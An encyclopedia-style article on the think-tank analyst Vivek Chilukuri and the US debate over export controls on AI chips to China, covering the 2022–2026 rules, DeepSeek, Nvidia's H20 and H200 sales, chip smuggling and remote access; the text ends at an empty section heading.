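# Vivek Chilukuri on AI chip export controls and US technology competition with China

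## Chilukuri's career and the chip rules at issue

Vivek Chilukuri is a technology policy analyst at a Washington think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), and runs its program on technology and national security. Since joining CNAS in October 2023, Chilukuri has written mainly about US-China competition to supply the world's advanced technology. A growing share of that work is about AI, specifically how far the United States should restrict China's access to advanced AI chips and how it can persuade other countries to build on American AI when Chinese firms offer cheaper alternatives.

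Chilukuri's early jobs were in foreign affairs rather than semiconductors. His CNAS staff biography, *Vivek Chilukuri*, lists a job on the Middle East and North Africa team of the National Democratic Institute, a nonprofit that supports elections and legislatures abroad, and another at the State Department, where he advised the under secretary for civilian security, democracy and human rights. A CNAS podcast note, *The U.S.–China Deep Tech Arms Race* (2026), describes the State Department work as counter-terrorism.

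Chilukuri began working on technology policy in the Senate, serving Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, as chief speechwriter, legislative director, deputy chief of staff, and senior advisor on technology and democracy. When CNAS (2023) announced Chilukuri's appointment, it credited Chilukuri with an "integral role" in drafting legislation on American technological competitiveness, the governance of digital platforms and AI, and broadband. The only statute it named was the Bipartisan Infrastructure Law of 2021, which funded high-speed internet in places that lacked it. Bennet also proposed a federal regulator for large online platforms in the Digital Platform Commission Act of 2022, but the announcement does not link Chilukuri to that bill. The Senate work probably partly explains why Chilukuri's later writing tends to end with a list of recommendations for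 a named agency or committee.

### CNAS and its money

The program Chilukuri runs focuses on AI, biotechnology and quantum information science. It also studies how the United States can promote secure digital infrastructure abroad, and it brings technologists and policymakers together.

CNAS takes money from individuals, companies, foundations and governments, and publishes a list of its donors every year. Its policy bars anonymous gifts, with occasional exceptions for individuals, and money from social-welfare organizations whose main activity is politics. Every donor has to accept in writing that CNAS keeps full control over what it publishes. CNAS also says that it does no lobbying. On the same page, it tells prospective corporate partners that they will have access to its experts and "shape strategic policy conversations". Even without editorial control, a donor can influence CNAS's work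 by deciding which subjects get a three-year project.

The Smith Richardson Foundation paid for the longest work discussed here, Chilukuri and Scanlon's *Countering the Digital Silk Road* (2025). Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, paid for another of the program's reports, on global compute. Chilukuri commented on a draft of that report, according to the report itself. Open Philanthropy also lists, under global catastrophic risks, a grant to CNAS of $5,149,398 over three years for work on AI policy and governance.

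Grantable's *Center for a New American Security Inc*, a compilation of tax filings, lists $12.2 million in grants from 32 funders between 2019 and 2024. Good Ventures gave the most, about $3.5 million, followed by Smith Richardson with $2.1 million. Open Philanthropy advises Good Ventures on its giving, so adding their figures together would count some money twice. The total is only a rough guide to the center's funding, because the filings record foundation grants and leave out most of what companies and governments pay.

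CNAS takes no institutional positions. A colleague's paper is therefore no evidence of what Chilukuri thinks, even when it comes from the same program.

### Why AI depends on chips

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, told the House select committee on China in April 2026 that compute is the most important input in the AI race, and that talent, data and cash are not what holds the competitors back. But better methods let developers do more with the same chips, so a shortage slows a developer down without setting a fixed limit on its progress.

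The kind of model behind a chatbot is a file of numbers called parameters, often hundreds of billions of them. To train it, the developer feeds it trillions of tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one), has it predict each next token, measures the error, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that error. Running the trained model to answer a question, which engineers call inference, computes the answer one token at a time without changing the parameters.

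By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Running it takes about 2 × N operations per token. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text would therefore take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. An Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, so the training would take some 475 years on one chip and about 17 days on ten thousand wired together.

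An answer of 1,000 tokens from the same model takes around half a second of one chip's time. A billion such answers a day would keep nearly 6,000 chips busy, and the true number would be higher because a chip running a model often waits for data from memory. Chips therefore limit how good a model a developer can build and how many people can use it.

Ordinary processors are badly suited to either job. Nearly all the arithmetic consists of multiplying large grids of numbers, and most of those multiplications do not depend on one another, so a chip with thousands of small calculating units can do many of them at once. According to a primer in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the advanced AI chips are mainly graphics processing units, which American companies such as Nvidia and AMD design. In a large training run the chips must also exchange results constantly, so the speed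 of the links between them matters almost as much as the speed of each chip. Link speed was a central criterion in the first American rule.

### How an export control works

An export control is a rule that forbids sending listed goods or technology abroad, or requires a government licence to do so. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the American rules for civilian goods that also have military uses. It keeps a list of controlled items, many of them defined by technical thresholds. Exporters check their product against the list and consider the destination, buyer and intended use to determine whether they need a licence. BIS decides on applications after consulting the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. For some kinds of export, it announces a "presumption of denial", meaning that applicants should expect a refusal.

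BIS uses the foreign direct product rule to extend the licence requirement to certain goods made in foreign factories if American technology or equipment helped to produce them. The rule can therefore apply to Nvidia's chips, which TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures in Taiwan. Because practically every advanced chip factory uses American tools, the rule reaches most of the world's advanced chips.

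### The rules of October 2022 and October 2023

On October 7, 2022, the Biden administration used these powers against China's AI industry as a whole. Earlier controls had mostly targeted particular companies, especially Huawei, but the new rule covered a whole class of chips for any buyer in China. It also restricted the equipment and know-how for making advanced chips, and barred Americans from helping certain Chinese factories without a licence.

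The official reason for the rules was the fear that advanced chips would speed up China's development of AI for its armed forces and for surveillance (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). In its announcement, BIS cited weapons of mass destruction, faster military decisions and human rights abuses. The United States also had a broader aim. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said that staying a couple of generations ahead in such technologies was no longer enough, and that the country should keep as large a lead as it could. That aim gives a reason to restrict chips for civilian buyers as well, since an army can later use a model trained in a commercial data center.

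The rule covered chips that met both of two thresholds. The first was a computing power score of at least 4,800, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Nvidia's A100, which performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, scores 4,992. The second was a speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips.

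A chip had to fail only one of the tests to stay legal, and Nvidia saw this at once. It released the A800 and then the H800, versions of the A100 and H100 for the Chinese market with slower links but practically the same power for AI calculations. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary first published in The Wire China, treats the H800 as matching the H100 in performance. This is slightly overstated, because slower links reduce performance when thousands of chips work together, though skilled engineers can recover much of the loss. According to the commentary, the Commerce Department understood its mistake within a month but took until October 2023 to correct it. Until then, Chinese companies could legally buy H800s, including DeepSeek, the AI lab that later brought the controls into question.

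BIS published the correction on October 17, 2023, one day before CNAS announced Chilukuri's appointment. The new rule dropped the link-speed test, so a score of 4,800 alone now brought a chip under control. That ended the legal sale of the A800 and H800. BIS also added a "performance density" measure, the score divided by the chip's area, to keep companies from avoiding the controls by selling several small, dense chips in place of one large one. A second band of restrictions covered weaker data-center chips, starting at a score of 2,400, or 1,600 for denser designs. Nvidia again designed a chip to stay below the threshold, the H20, which scores just under 2,400.

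The 2023 rule also required licences for sales to more than forty additional countries, and for sales anywhere in the world to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. The 2022 rule had left open the possibility that a Chinese company would buy chips through a subsidiary or middleman in another country.

Analysts disagree about what went wrong. The RAND commentary attributes the H800 to a drafting error in a workable policy, and the damage to the year it took to fix. *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, instead calls the chip controls largely a failure from the first day. It complains that the government penalizes companies for designing products that comply, then changes the rules. Both accounts fit the facts up to 2023. Any threshold gives companies a reason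 to design a product just below it, and BIS can either tolerate that product or move the threshold and upset the companies that relied on it.

ITIF does support one part of the policy, the joint effort with Japan and the Netherlands to deny China the most advanced chipmaking machines. It argues that only a few suppliers make those machines and China will struggle to replace them, whereas a ban on chips mostly gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Supporters of chip controls can reply that restricting machines limits what China will be able to make in a few years but doesn't stop it from importing chips now. This difference in timing is presumably why the 2022 rule contained both kinds of control.

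Both rules governed the sale and shipment of chips, which left a gap. A Chinese company could rent time over the internet on AI chips in a foreign-owned data center abroad without importing any chips.

### Chilukuri's main writings on AI

CNAS published all the works below except where the entry names another outlet.

- March 2024: *Indo-Pacific nations need to put more focus on cybersecurity*, in Nikkei Asia. AI is a secondary subject.
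- June 2025: *Cyber Crossroads in the Indo-Pacific*, with Lisa Curtis, Janet Egan, Morgan Peirce, Elizabeth Whatcott and Nathaniel Schochet. This too is chiefly about cybersecurity.
- October 2025: *Countering the Digital Silk Road*, with Ruby Scanlon. It draws on case studies of Indonesia, Brazil, Kenya and Saudi Arabia, which CNAS also published separately; Chilukuri and Scanlon wrote the ones on Kenya and Saudi Arabia together.
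- April 2026: *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution*, with Ruby Scanlon, who is the first author.
- October 2026: *A Closing Door on Open Weights? Implications for AI Sovereignty*, by Chilukuri alone.
- November 2026: *The Nvidia Scandal Is a Wake-Up Call for Congress*, with Emily Kilcrease, who is the first author. It followed the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.
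- Late 2026: *An AI Compromise Democrats and Republicans Can Embrace*, by Chilukuri alone.

Chilukuri and Scanlon also compiled an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China with a third contributor, who wrote *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*. The index covers 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions. Chilukuri has also written for Foreign Policy, TIME and Lawfare.

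## The case for limiting China's access to AI chips

Chilukuri made the case for chip controls at a moment when many people thought the controls had failed. On January 20, 2025, the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem in writing before it answers. R1 performed about as well as o1, OpenAI's comparable model, and anyone could download it. Eight days later War on the Rocks, a national security publication, ran a panel of four experts, Chilukuri, Beecher and colleagues' *Is China or the United States Winning the Race in AI Innovation?* (2025). Chilukuri's own contribution is two paragraphs long and has three premises:

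- DeepSeek caught up through more efficient algorithms, a route it had to take because the controls limited its access to advanced chips.
- AI models need a great deal of compute to run as well as to train.
- The chips available in China are inadequate or increasingly outdated.

Chilukuri concluded that China "will likely struggle to keep pace through algorithmic improvements alone", that a shortage of compute will hold back the use of AI there, and that Chinese models will fall further behind. This forecast depends on the United States and its partners enforcing the controls better, and on the United States building more computing infrastructure and protecting both that infrastructure and its sensitive intellectual property.

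The argument also depends on American labs being able to copy efficient methods, a step Chilukuri left out. In this case they could, because DeepSeek published most of its methods. If two labs use the same algorithms, the one with ten times the chips keeps its tenfold advantage.

### How DeepSeek built R1

DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model, V3, whose technical report explains where the savings came from. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it splits most of them into groups called experts and uses only 37 billion for any one token. Training on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the 6 × N × D rule. Using all the parameters for every token would take 18 times as many operations, though the model would probably also be somewhat better.

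Training DeepSeek's V3 model took 2,788,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, according to *DeepSeek*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to about $5.6 million, the figure many headlines were based on. It excludes earlier experiments, salaries and the cost of buying the chips.

The design of V3 supports Chilukuri's claim that scarcity pushed DeepSeek towards efficiency. To cope with the H800's slower links, DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing blocks to manage traffic between chips. They would have had less reason to do this with unrestricted H100s.

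But DeepSeek had ample access to advanced chips. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, citing the Financial Times, reports that its parent company, the trading firm High-Flyer, had more than 10,000 Nvidia A100s by mid-2022, before any controls applied, and that only four other Chinese companies owned that many. Gregory Allen, an analyst at CSIS, told a House committee that Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion in the year when the A800 and H800 were legal, although nobody outside the company knows how much of that was for those two chips. Nvidia may also have helped DeepSeek directly. According to Takshashila Institution's *The Logic of US-China AI Competition* (2026), the House select committee on China found that Nvidia had given the lab extensive technical assistance.

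All this makes R1 weaker evidence of what a Chinese lab can do without good chips, whichever side cites it. Supporters of controls take this as a reason to close the gaps. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* argues that because a new generation of chips takes two to three years to develop and ship, the 2023 limits would begin to hurt only as the stockpiled chips aged.

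Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University, who was on the same panel, accepts that scarcity made DeepSeek efficient but draws the opposite lesson. He told AFP, in Bangkok Post's *DeepSeek's 'Sputnik moment' exposes holes in US chip curbs*, that the controls cannot prevent other countries from developing frontier models, because nobody can contain a general-purpose technology. Much of the disagreement is about what the controls are meant to achieve. Ding focuses on whether China can build such models at all, and R1, released in January 2025, showed that it can. That one release could not settle Chilukuri's question of whether China can keep up and put the models to wide use.

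### The compute needed to run models

Chilukuri's point about running models has become stronger since R1, because models that reason in writing produce far more text. If the 100-billion-parameter model from the previous section wrote 10,000 tokens of reasoning for each answer, instead of 1,000 tokens in all, a billion answers a day would require about 58,000 chips, up from nearly 6,000.

Running models, known as inference, is now also part of training them. A lab can have a model attempt a problem many times, keep the attempts that reach the right answer, and train on those. For this reason, *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, treats inference as central to training. Sam Winter-Levy made a related point in an interview with the Carnegie Endowment (2025), saying that a lab with more chips can run more experiments, generate more data and offer its best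 models to more people. By August 2025, access to chips for inference was the bottleneck on the growth of China's AI industry, according to an Economist report quoted in the newsletter Transformer.

However, many applications don't need advanced chips, as the engineering professor Rakesh Kumar points out in *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war* (Kumar, 2025). This is a good reply to anyone who expects chip controls to keep AI out of Chinese weapons altogether, since a small target-recognition model can run on a cheap processor. It matters less for Chilukuri's claim, which is about how widely China can adopt large models.

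### Do the controls backfire?

The day after the War on the Rocks panel, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that controls meant to slow China's AI progress might be speeding it up. The more common version of this objection concerns China's chip industry. Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia order from Huawei, which gains revenue and a large group of engineers who find the faults in its chips and software. Without the controls, few of these companies would have chosen the worse product. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) predicts that this will eventually weaken American leadership. In *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, Castro (2026) argues that the controls have already strengthened rival AI ecosystems.

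The 2022 controls surely strengthened China's drive for self-reliance. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, a research note sceptical of selling chips to China, concedes that they "turbocharged" it. But Beijing had adopted that goal years earlier and could have pursued it without the controls.

Extra orders would raise Huawei's output quickly only if weak demand was holding the company back. Production estimates suggest that it instead lacks chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory (the stacked memory that sits beside an AI chip), in which case extra orders would mostly make customers wait longer. David Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official, cited IFP figures to the Senate Banking Committee that measure production in equivalents of Nvidia's B300 chip. They put American production in 2026 at about 6.89 million chips and Huawei's at between 62,000 and 160,000, a ratio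 of at least 43 to 1. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) briefing also expected Huawei's next chip to be weaker than its current one.

The long-run effects are harder to judge. Today's orders pay for research into better machines, and Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had apparently built a prototype of the most advanced kind of chipmaking tool. A policy could reduce China's compute for several years but leave the country with a stronger chip industry in the 2030s.

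Export controls also cost American companies money. China provided 13 percent of Nvidia's revenue in 2024. In 2025 the company wrote off $5.5 billion in H20 chips, and Jensen Huang, its chief executive, valued the Chinese market at $50 billion for 2026, according to Transport Topics' *Trump Team Resists Nvidia, Upholds AI Export Curbs to China*. Huang also argued that half the world's AI developers are in China and that the United States should want them building on American technology. Developers who write software for Nvidia chips have to redo some of it to switch to other chips, which gives Nvidia, and perhaps Washington, some leverage over them.

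While chips are scarce, Nvidia loses less revenue from limits on sales to China than it seems. The factories and memory suppliers it depends on cannot meet demand, so it can usually sell those chips to someone else. The objection about lost revenue gets stronger if the shortage ends. On influence, Janet Egan, Chilukuri's deputy at CNAS, argued in a piece republished by CNAS (2025) that AI labs under no political pressure have moved off Nvidia's technology, so Chinese labs with a national mandate to leave probably can too.

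How much these costs matter depends on how valuable a delay is. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* argues for looser controls on the assumption that AI far beyond human ability is not close. If progress is slow, a lead of a few months matters little and market share matters more. That assumption has become less plausible, because during 2026 AI systems proved famous open conjectures and took on a growing share of the research at the leading labs. A lead of a few months is more valuable when each month brings larger gains.

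### The forecast and the models of 2026

Chilukuri predicted that the gap between American and Chinese AI would widen, but measured in time, it has not obviously done so. R1 matched a model OpenAI had first previewed four months earlier, although Chilukuri noted that it trailed the newer o3. In December 2026, the best Chinese models are still some months behind the best public American ones. Time may be the wrong measure, since the same number of months covers a larger difference in ability when progress is faster. Even so, a reader of the forecast in January 2025 would probably have expected Chinese labs to be further behind by now.

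Part of the explanation may be distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to reproduce the answers. This saves compute because the developer's model doesn't have to find good solutions by trial and error. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much distillation contributes because developers seldom publish their training data.

Distillation fits Chilukuri's argument, however much Chinese labs rely on it. Chilukuri's forecast was conditional on American labs protecting their intellectual property, and they have not done so if Chinese labs are copying their models on a large scale. Distillation also requires a stronger model to copy from, so it is better for following closely than for taking the lead. And it does little for a company that has trained a good model but lacks the chips to serve its customers.

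Chinese developers say that chips are the constraint. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. Gulf News reprinted the remark in *DeepSeek's AI model tests limits of US restrictions on Nvidia chips* when R1 came out. Feith reports similar statements from leaders at Alibaba and Tencent.

The record since 2025 can't settle the argument, partly because Chinese companies have used American chips remotely in data centers abroad, and partly because of smuggling. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reported that researchers had found traces of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips in Chinese models. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Admits Computers With Company's Chips Are Being Smuggled* (Sruti, 2026) reported that Huang told the Senate in December 2026 that people are smuggling computers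 with Nvidia chips into China. A small gap between American and Chinese AI could therefore mean that chips matter less than Chilukuri thought, or that Chinese labs had more of them than the rules allowed.

This protects the forecast from refutation, which is also a weakness. If enforcement never becomes good enough, the forecast's supporters can blame every strong Chinese model on gaps in the controls. A fairer test would compare models by the compute used to build them, or check whether Chinese releases slow after Washington closes a particular route around the controls.

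Chilukuri's own emphasis has since moved towards deployment. According to the notes to his May 2026 interview on the TechSurge podcast, the real lesson of DeepSeek is the difference between building a model and deploying AI at scale, and he thinks Washington's policy is weighted far too much towards restriction, at the expense of helping American companies "run faster". This is consistent with the 2025 argument, which paired controls with building at home, and Chilukuri does not expect controls alone to win the competition.

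### The H20 and H200 sales

In 2025 the Trump administration approved sales to China of two Nvidia chips that test the argument in different ways. The H20 is weak at calculation but good at running models, while the H200 is strong at both.

BIS scores a chip's computing power by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. If a chip handles numbers of several lengths, BIS uses the length that gives the highest score. The H20 performs 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368. The H200 performs 989 trillion, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824.

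| Chip | TPP | Multiple of the 4,800 threshold | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 0.49 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB per second |
| H100 | 15,824 | 3.3 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB per second |
| H200 | 15,824 | 3.3 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB per second |

The H20 also falls below the density threshold in the 2023 rule. Its performance density is about 2.9, and the rule controls chips with its score only at 3.2 or above. On these measures it is a weak chip, with less than a sixth of the H100's computing power.

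People still wanted the H20 because of its memory bandwidth, shown in the last column. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can read data from its memory, and the chip has to read every parameter the model uses to produce one token. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at one byte each takes up 70 GB. At 4,000 GB per second, the H20 reads the parameters in 17.5 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for that token takes about half a millisecond. An H100 does the arithmetic much faster but needs 21 milliseconds to read the parameters, so the H20 is about a fifth quicker for a single user.

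This advantage shrinks when many people use the model at once, because the chip can read the parameters once and apply them to everyone's next token. At around 40 users, the H20 takes as long to do the arithmetic as to read the parameters, and with more users the H100 becomes faster. The H100 is also much faster at processing long prompts. In a letter reported in The Decoder's *Former officials say Nvidia's H20 chip will aid China's military AI*, former officials warned that the H20 outperforms the H100 at inference, which is true only for some workloads. Nvidia called their criticism "misguided".

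Chilukuri's argument implies a flaw in the threshold, which the H20 illustrates. If China struggles both to train and to run models, a rule that measures only processing power will miss some of the chips that help most. The administration seemed to recognize this in April 2025, when it required licences for the H20 and other chips that matched its memory bandwidth or link speed, but it reversed itself in July. In August, President Trump called the H20 "obsolete" and confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from sales of such chips to China, as Fortune (2025) reported.

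Two weeks after the July reversal, Chilukuri told the Indian business outlet mint that the country putting more money and chips into big data centers will be able to train more models and earn more from AI (CNAS's *The Country Which Throws More Money Into Big Data Centres* (2025)). That reasoning counts against large chip sales to China, but Chilukuri was explaining why the United States leads, not judging the H20 deal.

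CNAS's *Scrapping AI Export Controls Is Self-Defeating* (2025), a letter published in The Wall Street Journal that August, attacks the deal more directly. It calls the controls a "strategic speed bump" that was never meant to be a wall. The letter should not count as Chilukuri's, since CNAS's *Sharper* (2025), a roundup from the same month, credits its chip commentaries to Geoffrey Gertz, Janet Egan, Liza Tobin, Lennart Heim and Matt Pottinger.

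On December 8, 2025, Trump went much further and said Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China (Fortune (2025)). One reason, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025), was that Huawei already offered AI systems of comparable performance. Huawei gets that performance by wiring together hundreds of its weaker chips. Each system uses so much of Huawei's limited output that China as a whole remains short of compute, even though a single system can match Nvidia's.

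On January 13, 2026, BIS put the decision into a rule that replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and have less than 6.5 TB per second of memory bandwidth. The rule added memory bandwidth as a criterion but set the limit high enough for the H200 to qualify. It also caps exports of each chip at half the number sold in the United States. In CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), Egan and her colleague James Sanders estimate that this cap would let China buy the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s, while China's own production for 2026 would be around 390,000, with a wide margin of error.

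These figures count against the claim that controls backfire by helping Huawei, at least in the short run and as long as China would actually buy the American chips. Even if all 390,000 domestic chips existed only because of the controls, China would still have had more than twice as much new compute in 2026 by making none and importing the full quota.

Beijing was not sure that it wanted Nvidia's chips. In September 2025, weeks after Washington cleared the H20 for export, it had told companies to stop buying Nvidia products. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) takes this as proof that the American ban had helped China by reserving its market for domestic chipmakers. Beijing's instruction is at least as good evidence against the administration's hope that sales would keep China dependent on American chips. David Sacks, the White House official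 who had promoted that strategy, said within a week of the H200 announcement that China was "rejecting our chips" (Bloomberg Government's *China Is 'Rejecting' H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025)).

The Chinese government later let in some H200s with conditions. Its hesitation is easy to understand. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy*, a study of the Chinese debate, describes the sudden halt to H20 sales in April 2025 as a lesson in the danger of relying on a chip that Washington can take away. In November 2026 Nvidia itself stopped selling AI chips to China, even though it still had American approval. Harvey Jones, its new chair, said that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

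## Enforcing the chip rules and the role of Congress

Chilukuri's January 2025 forecast assumed that the United States would enforce its chip controls better. Nearly two years later, Chilukuri and Emily Kilcrease, who directs CNAS's program on energy, economics and security, wrote about its failure to do so in *The Nvidia Scandal Is a Wake-Up Call for Congress*, for CNAS, and *The Real Nvidia Scandal*, for Foreign Affairs. In the Foreign Affairs essay, quoted in Political Wire's *The Real Nvidia Scandal* (2026), they describe export-control policy as "riddled with loopholes, hobbled by incapacity and infighting, and divorced from clear strategy" and warn that the United States could lose its advantage in AI as a result.

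These problems need separate fixes. Hiring more inspectors cannot stop a transaction that the rules allow, and tightening the rules achieves little if BIS has nobody to check compliance. Neither helps much if the administration hasn't decided whether it wants to deny China chips or sell them.

### The Nvidia affair

The scandal concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that bought Nvidia chips for data centers in Southeast Asia. In October 2025 The New York Times reported that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion worth, and that the Commerce Department was investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies get around the controls. Nvidia said at the time that it had no reason to believe anyone had diverted the chips.

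An allegation emerged a year later that Chinese intelligence had targeted Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Kilcrease and Chilukuri call a former Megaspeed executive who was close to Huang "a potential Chinese asset". Huang resigned in November 2026, and Nvidia reinstated him later that month. Bangura (2026) reported in *Nvidia announces new national security compliance programs* that the company then expanded its checks on exports and security.

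Two House committees interviewed Huang on December 1, and the Senate Banking Committee questioned him two days later, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Lawmakers accused him of "willful blindness" to national security. Schifrin (2026) reported in *'Willful blindness'* that Huang repeatedly denied knowing about key parts of the business or having a role in vetting. The senators also wanted to know how many chips had reached China and how. McGuire examines the questions the hearing left unanswered in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

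A company in Megaspeed's position could have rented a great deal of compute to Chinese customers without breaking any export rule, so the policy argument doesn't depend on whether the spying allegation is true. Kilcrease and Chilukuri similarly say that the scandal exposed a problem bigger than one man or company.

### Resale through third countries

Smuggling works because the rules treat countries differently. Advanced chips need a licence to be shipped to China, but generally have not needed one to be shipped to Malaysia, as long as the buyer has no Chinese parent company. A smuggler therefore sets up or hires a company that looks like an ordinary local buyer. That company orders servers containing the chips from a distributor or server maker, which checks the stated buyer and destination before shipping them. The buyer then sends the servers on to China, which is illegal without a licence,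 but by then the goods are abroad and the American seller may not know.

American prosecutors described a small version of this in an indictment that Fortune (2025) reported. The defendants allegedly found customers in China and placed orders through Janford, a front company that claimed to be in real estate but, according to the authorities, never did a property deal. They allegedly sent 400 Nvidia A100s to China in two shipments between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement disrupted two more shipments, which allegedly included ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and another 50 H200s.

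Cases of this size hardly affect the competition between the two countries. Repeating the training of DeepSeek's V3 on 400 A100s would take about two years, assuming the chips reach the same share of their peak speed as the H100 in the earlier estimate.

Fortune (2026) describes a much larger case, an alleged scheme to divert through Southeast Asia $2.5 billion worth of servers made by the American company Supermicro. At roughly $350,000 for a server with eight chips, that would be about 57,000 chips. The defendant who sat on Supermicro's board has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors have not charged the company.

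Nobody knows how many AI chips have been smuggled into China. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), which Chilukuri gave feedback on but did not write, estimates that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a median of 140,000. That range is so wide that smuggling could be a nuisance or one of China's main sources of compute. David Feith took the second view in his June 2026 Senate testimony, saying that recent news of smuggling and loopholes suggested "vast quantities" of the most advanced American AI technology had reached China.

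### Remote access and the November 2026 rule

Renting chips abroad is easier than smuggling them into China. A company without a Chinese parent can buy chips and install them in a country such as Malaysia. A Chinese lab can then rent them, send its data and code over the internet, train its model there and download the result, all without a chip entering China. With 2,000 rented H800s, a lab could have repeated the training of DeepSeek's V3 in 58 days.

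This was legal for years partly because export-control law covers goods, software and technology, and it is doubtful whether renting out computing time counts as exporting any of them. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS clear authority over such rentals.

BIS issued its own rule on November 16, 2026, days after the Nvidia scandal broke, and it took effect on November 19. The rule requires licences for advanced AI chips used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026). The licence requirement thus applies to the chips, which BIS clearly can regulate, and depends on who uses them. The rule is also meant to counter smuggling, according to PBS News' *U.S. works to close loophole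 that let China access advanced AI chips* (2026).

A lab can try to get around the BIS rule by splitting its work among several data centers to stay below what counts as "significant." This works poorly for training one large model, which needs fast links between its chips, but it works well for serving customers, since each data center can run its own copy of the model. A Chinese company can also rent through an intermediary that hides its ownership, and the data center's operator, who earns money from the contract, has little reason to look closely. Because BIS made the rule without Congress, this administration or a later one can withdraw it as quickly as this one reversed itself on the H20.

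Still, the rule closes a large enough route to test Chilukuri's forecast. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to Nvidia chips overseas (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, November 2026). Moonshot might have reasons to exaggerate, but a visible delay in 2027 would be better evidence than any available when Chilukuri made the forecast.

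Mueller, in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, objects that controls on compute cannot work without covering more and more of the digital economy. The history supports this, since controls that began with chips sold to China now reach foreign data centers with Chinese customers. Each extension closed a real gap and gave more foreign companies a reason to worry about buying American. Stuttaford (2026), in *Nvidia*, welcomes the rule as overdue but asks whether Beijing will retaliate.

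### A weak agency and an unsettled policy

BIS has a small budget and staff for enforcing the chip rules. Its annual budget was about $191 million in 2024, less than a tenth of the value of the servers in the alleged Supermicro scheme. According to the CNAS smuggling paper, BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. If smugglers moved 140,000 chips in eight-chip servers, they would have moved 17,500 servers, each of which could be stored in any warehouse with a loading dock.

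BIS also struggles with routine licensing. In August 2025, Reuters reported that turmoil at the agency had left thousands of licence applications stuck. The delays do the most harm to exporters who follow the rules, since smugglers don't apply for licences.

More money would help with inspections and paperwork but would not settle what the controls are for. In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds contrast robust enforcement with a transactional approach to China, and they think a middle path is more likely than either. After the administration's reversals on the H20 and H200, an enforcement officer in Singapore could reasonably wonder how hard to pursue a chip shipment that Washington might approve next month.

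Bond and Lucas (2026) reported in *Why the Nvidia scandal is a national security issue* that the scandal has brought the administration's own conduct under scrutiny. *TIMELINE*, by the campaign group Public Citizen, accuses Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department of mishandling the affair. On the right, Scissors and Wong (2026) say in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, a commentary for the American Enterprise Institute, that Washington cannot claim to want to win the AI race while it knowingly protects loopholes. Kilcrease and Chilukuri's diagnosis is similar, and all three pieces fault the government more than the smugglers.

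### Does licensing breed corruption?

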